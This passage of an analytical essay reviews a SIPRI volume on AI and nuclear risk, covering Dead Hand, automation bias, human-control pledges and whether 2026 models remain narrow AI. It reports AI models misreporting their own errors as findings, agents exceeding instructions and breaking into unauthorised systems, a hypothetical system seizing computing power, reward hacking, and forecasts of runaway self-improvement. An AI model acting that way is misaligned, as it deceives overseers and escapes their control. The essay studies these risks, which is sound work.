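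Contributors to the volume disagree about how close the Petrov incident came to disaster. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, writes that Petrov is widely thought to have prevented a probable nuclear escalation. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher at SIPRI, points out that the launch decision was not Petrov's to make and that other warning sources did not support the satellite alert. More senior officers might therefore have caught the mistake, though Topychkanov still thinks the risk of a wrong order was high.

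The Soviet Union later went further towards automatic retaliation with a system known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. In Borrie's account, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. The system then monitored ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces.

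Topychkanov describes a more automatic version under its Russian name, Perimetr. It sends a yes-or-no request to one command post after another and starts retaliation only if none replies, although authorised people can cancel the process at any stage. Some specialists doubt that the full system was ever activated. Russia shut it down in 1995, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was working again.

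Dead Hand did not need machine learning. Borrie compares it to an automated telephone exchange that follows simple if–then rules. He also asks how much difference the officers in the bunker would have made, since they had practised following a checklist and would probably have followed it without exercising much judgement.

Dead Hand also had a serious argument in its favour. Soviet leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. The Soviet government weakened that argument by keeping the system secret, because a system American planners didn't know about could not deter them.

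The false alarms show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that a sceptical officer or a second sensor can catch the error. They do not show how often such failures happen, because governments keep most of the records secret. They also do not show that people are more reliable than machines. In 1979 a person made the mistake and an independent radar exposed it. In 1980 officers passed on two false reports before correcting them. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles.

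If the chance of an accidental nuclear launch had been 4.5% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through 65 years without one (0.955^65 ≈ 0.05). The absence of such a launch therefore makes a much higher constant risk unlikely, but it doesn't show that the risk was small enough to accept. The three false alarms are only indirect evidence about machine learning, since a bad chip and a misplaced tape are not failures of a trained network. The 1983 case is the closest parallel, because the satellites' software misread an unusual natural scene.

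### Better information, pressure and belief

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the main reply to this pessimism in chapter 9. He argues that software can notice patterns faster than people can, so a system that worked well could give leaders more time to decide. It could also take over repetitive work in which tired or distracted people make mistakes, and provide another way of passing on orders. In chapter 7, Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues more specifically that machine learning might help radars tell missiles from aircraft or birds, and so reduce false alarms. The table above supports this point, because cutting false alarms tenfold made an alarm ten times as credible.

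People tend to stop questioning a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the algorithm. Petrov was suspicious partly because his system was new. An officer who had worked with an excellent system for ten years would have less reason to doubt it and less practice at doubting it. Better software could therefore produce fewer false alarms but make each one more dangerous. Whether it lowered the overall risk would depend on which effect was larger, and the volume contains no measurements of either in a nuclear setting.

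Stoutland also doubts that governments will wait until they know. He writes that the benefits "may prove irresistible" to developers and officials. His precedent is computer networking, which brought great advantages but left critical systems that nobody could fully secure. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest for states that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike. Such a state might accept an unreliable automated system because it considers the alternative worse. This weakens any argument that AI's limits will keep it out of nuclear forces.

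In chapter 11, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warns that a government that wrongly believes an enemy's AI can find its submarines or mobile missiles may build more weapons or prepare to launch sooner. He therefore wants nuclear powers to communicate clearly about their AI capabilities. This is sensible but hard to do. Inspectors cannot judge software by looking at it, the way they can count missiles, and a government that proves its system is weak also shows its enemies how to defeat that system.

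Horowitz thought the greatest danger might come from conventional weapons. If AI speeds up ordinary warfare, a state that fears sudden defeat may delegate nuclear authority to lower-ranking officers or strike first. Later work at SIPRI developed this concern. Vladislav Chernavskikh's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still listed unreliable output and a lack of good data among the obstacles to using AI in nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warned that AI in military systems outside nuclear forces could shorten the time for decisions and give commanders recommendations they could not properly examine.

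For example, a program might recommend bombing a radar because it guides anti-aircraft missiles. If the same radar also gives warning of nuclear attack, the enemy may mistake the bombing for the start of a nuclear strike. A commander with only two minutes to decide, and no explanation of the recommendation, might not ask what else the radar does. The AI in this example is not part of a nuclear weapon, so a rule that covered only nuclear systems would not prevent the mistake.

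### Promises of human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea took part in neither joint statement.

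The 2022 commitments cover both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that reaches the leader making it, while Biden and Xi's 2024 promise covers only the decision. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from a machine-learning system would still have kept the 2024 promise.

The United States and China returned to the subject when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

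China gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The phrase was familiar from the leaders' September talks (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

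Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 promise because it covers military decisions of every kind, but it is also vaguer. He did not mention nuclear launch specifically, and "major" is open to interpretation. He also spoke of "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and it is unclear whether that would include a modest program that sorts radar signals, let alone a rule-based system like Dead Hand. A binding worldwide agreement looked unlikely to settle these questions soon because Trump opposed global rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the day before Bessent spoke. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

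## Whether AI is still narrow, judged by systems in use

Boulanin wrote in the primer that the AI in use was narrow, and that even the most optimistic researchers admitted AGI would stay in "the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future". The volume's executive summary and Boulanin's concluding chapter 15 advised policymakers not to worry about superintelligent systems that resist human control. On this view, the real problem was that armed forces might overlook the limitations of the AI they already had.

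### The source for the AGI claim

Boulanin's footnote to the AGI sentence cites a 2017 item on the technology news site Futurism about Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and a director of engineering at Google. Kurzweil was an optimist, but he made no such admission. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as predicting that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2029, only ten years after SIPRI published the primer. The 2045 date is for the singularity, a more extreme change in which people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

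Kurzweil did dismiss the idea that AI would enslave humanity as unrealistic, but that is a view about what AI would do, not when it would arrive. His test for 2029 was the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a person in conversation. That is easier than meeting Boulanin's definition of AGI, because a program might pass without matching a person's understanding of the world. Kurzweil's date may therefore not be a date for AGI in Boulanin's sense, but it still can't support a claim that optimists had given up on AGI for the foreseeable future.

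Boulanin was more accurate in the preceding sentence, which said that researchers strongly disagreed about whether AGI would ever be possible. By late 2026 some forecasters expected even faster progress than Kurzweil had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

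### One model, many tasks

Boulanin defines narrow AI as AI that is restricted to specific tasks and unreliable outside them. In 2019 it was natural to treat these two properties as one, because a system like Libratus could only play poker, and the question of its reliability at other tasks did not arise.

The leading models of 2026 no longer have the first property. The same model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, and work as an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser. General-purpose models have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also says the writer Ethan Mollick asked the model to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original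 academic research. Mollick called it "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities were very broad but very uneven.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to put a number on how difficult a task a model can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled people to do a task and record how long they take. They run each model on the same tasks several times, then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

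p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run by itself. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Faisal (2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that the longest tasks take a person about a working week (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

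The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Such an error is a real possibility because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

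A horizon also reflects far lower reliability than a weapon needs. If, for illustration, β is 1 and h is 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under 7 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

The length of a task also does not show whether a particular model will fail at it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

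### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Because most jobs are messier, the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's.

In the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. A careful person might also have set the limit too low, but would probably have noticed the mistake on seeing the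 results.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. But the gap between models was large. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

That result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Its researchers had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and they now partly automate that step. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will tend to fail the ones that remain. The test is better evidence about which kinds of work are still hard for models. Hong and colleagues found that models did well at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse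 where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples.

METR found a similar divide. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this sort of work. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

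The divide also appears in companies' own figures. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whose analysis Faisal summarises, used internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. After an adjustment, he estimated that the time horizon on their employees' real tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours.

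One likely reason for the divide is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right, as it can with a program or a formal proof. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good.

The models of 2026 can do more than one job, so they aren't narrow in that sense, but they still have something like the second property in Boulanin's definition. They are far more dependable on some kinds of task than on others, and the boundary is harder to find than it was for Libratus because their makers never specified it. The errors on easy pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* are another example of this unevenness. Boulanin offers a choice between narrow AI and AGI, and these models fit neither category well. A reader who learned only those two categories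 might now make the serious mistake of concluding that any model that isn't AGI must be a single-purpose tool.

### Neglected limitations or unintended goals

Boulanin's advice to worry about neglected limitations is reasonable because a machine does not have to be clever to contribute to a disaster. The Soviet satellite system of 1983 was crude, and the danger was that officers might believe its output. People choose what a system is connected to and whether anyone checks its output, so a government that understands a system's limitations can prevent many accidents without settling questions about superintelligence.

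Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) strengthen this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Nuclear forces change even more slowly, as the floppy disks show. On this view, officials have time to learn what a system can't do before they depend on it, and the danger is that they won't use that time.

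However, Kapoor and colleagues would not endorse everything in chapter 15. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. But in 2026 the three researchers say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. Their early results suggest that such automation is not close, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among several. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when other defences fail.

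The opposing case starts from a problem that Scheftelowitsch, one of Boulanin's contributors, describes in chapter 3. An autonomous system needs a goal in a form a machine can process, which means a function that takes the state of the world, as the system observes it, and returns either a yes-or-no answer or a score. The system pursues exactly that goal, so it doesn't account for anything the designer left out.

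Scheftelowitsch imagines a system that has to find the shortest route for delivering mail. Given enough capability, it might try to seize all the available computing power, because this would help and nobody had ruled it out. He calls superintelligence hypothetical and says that systems without it can also pursue their goals in unintended ways, as when a game-playing program exploited a bug to score points. When several systems pursue different goals, their interactions can also produce results that none of their owners wanted. For example, trading programs have set off sudden market crashes by reacting to one another's sales.

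He considers goal specification the most important of the challenges he discusses, because it would remain even if a system's observation, modelling and decision-making were perfect. Boulanin leaves it out of the primer, and it is not among the four limitations of AI he lists in chapter 15 (brittleness, opacity, bias and vulnerability to attack). The omission is significant because better engineering should make a system less brittle, but a system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at achieving it.

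Scheftelowitsch's account needs some updating because he assumed that a machine would do what its operator specified, "no more and no less". People now give agents instructions in ordinary language, which the agents have to interpret. During 2026, agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions, and some broke into computer systems they had no permission to enter. These agents were not superintelligent and no nuclear weapons were involved, but policymakers could no longer dismiss unintended goals as fiction.

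The people most worried about such systems also think little time is left. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues quote METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, each improvement could speed up the next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this could happen within a year and would probably kill everyone, though he acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that developers may stop.

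If governments need years to write rules and train inspectors, they must start before there is proof that a superintelligent system exists. An AI agent inside an AI company can also do harm even if no defence ministry has adopted it.

The evidence for the acceleration is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations. The case also rests partly on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but the top two models on that index still failed every task in Epoch's workplace test. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast without a matching gain in the judgement that research requires.

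Boulanin's advice about limitations remains sound whether or not a forecast of superintelligence in a year or two proves right. But the executive summary was wrong to present that advice as an alternative to worrying about control, because someone who trusts an agent too much may give it the access it needs to pursue a goal nobody intended.

### Systems with one job

Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models that companies run in large data centres, but many weapons use quite different systems. A missile seeker's only task may be to pick out a ship in a radar image, within a fraction of a second and on a small onboard computer. Boulanin's 2019 description may still fit a learned system of this kind well.

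General-purpose models and the narrow AI in weapons are not completely separate, because a general-purpose model could help write the seeker's software or summarise the intelligence that a commander uses to choose a target. A mistake in either task might affect an attack even if the weapon itself contained only narrow AI. A primer written now would have to explain both kinds of system and how they connect.

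Boulanin's recent work suggests that his priorities have changed less than the technology. In February 2026 he and Netta Goussac published *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*. Its subject is close to the concern in chapter 15 that armed forces might overlook what AI can't do. General-purpose models are also usually replaced faster than missile seekers, which makes them harder to evaluate before buying. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October and its successor in November, so an armed force that spent a year evaluating such a model might finish after the supplier had replaced it.
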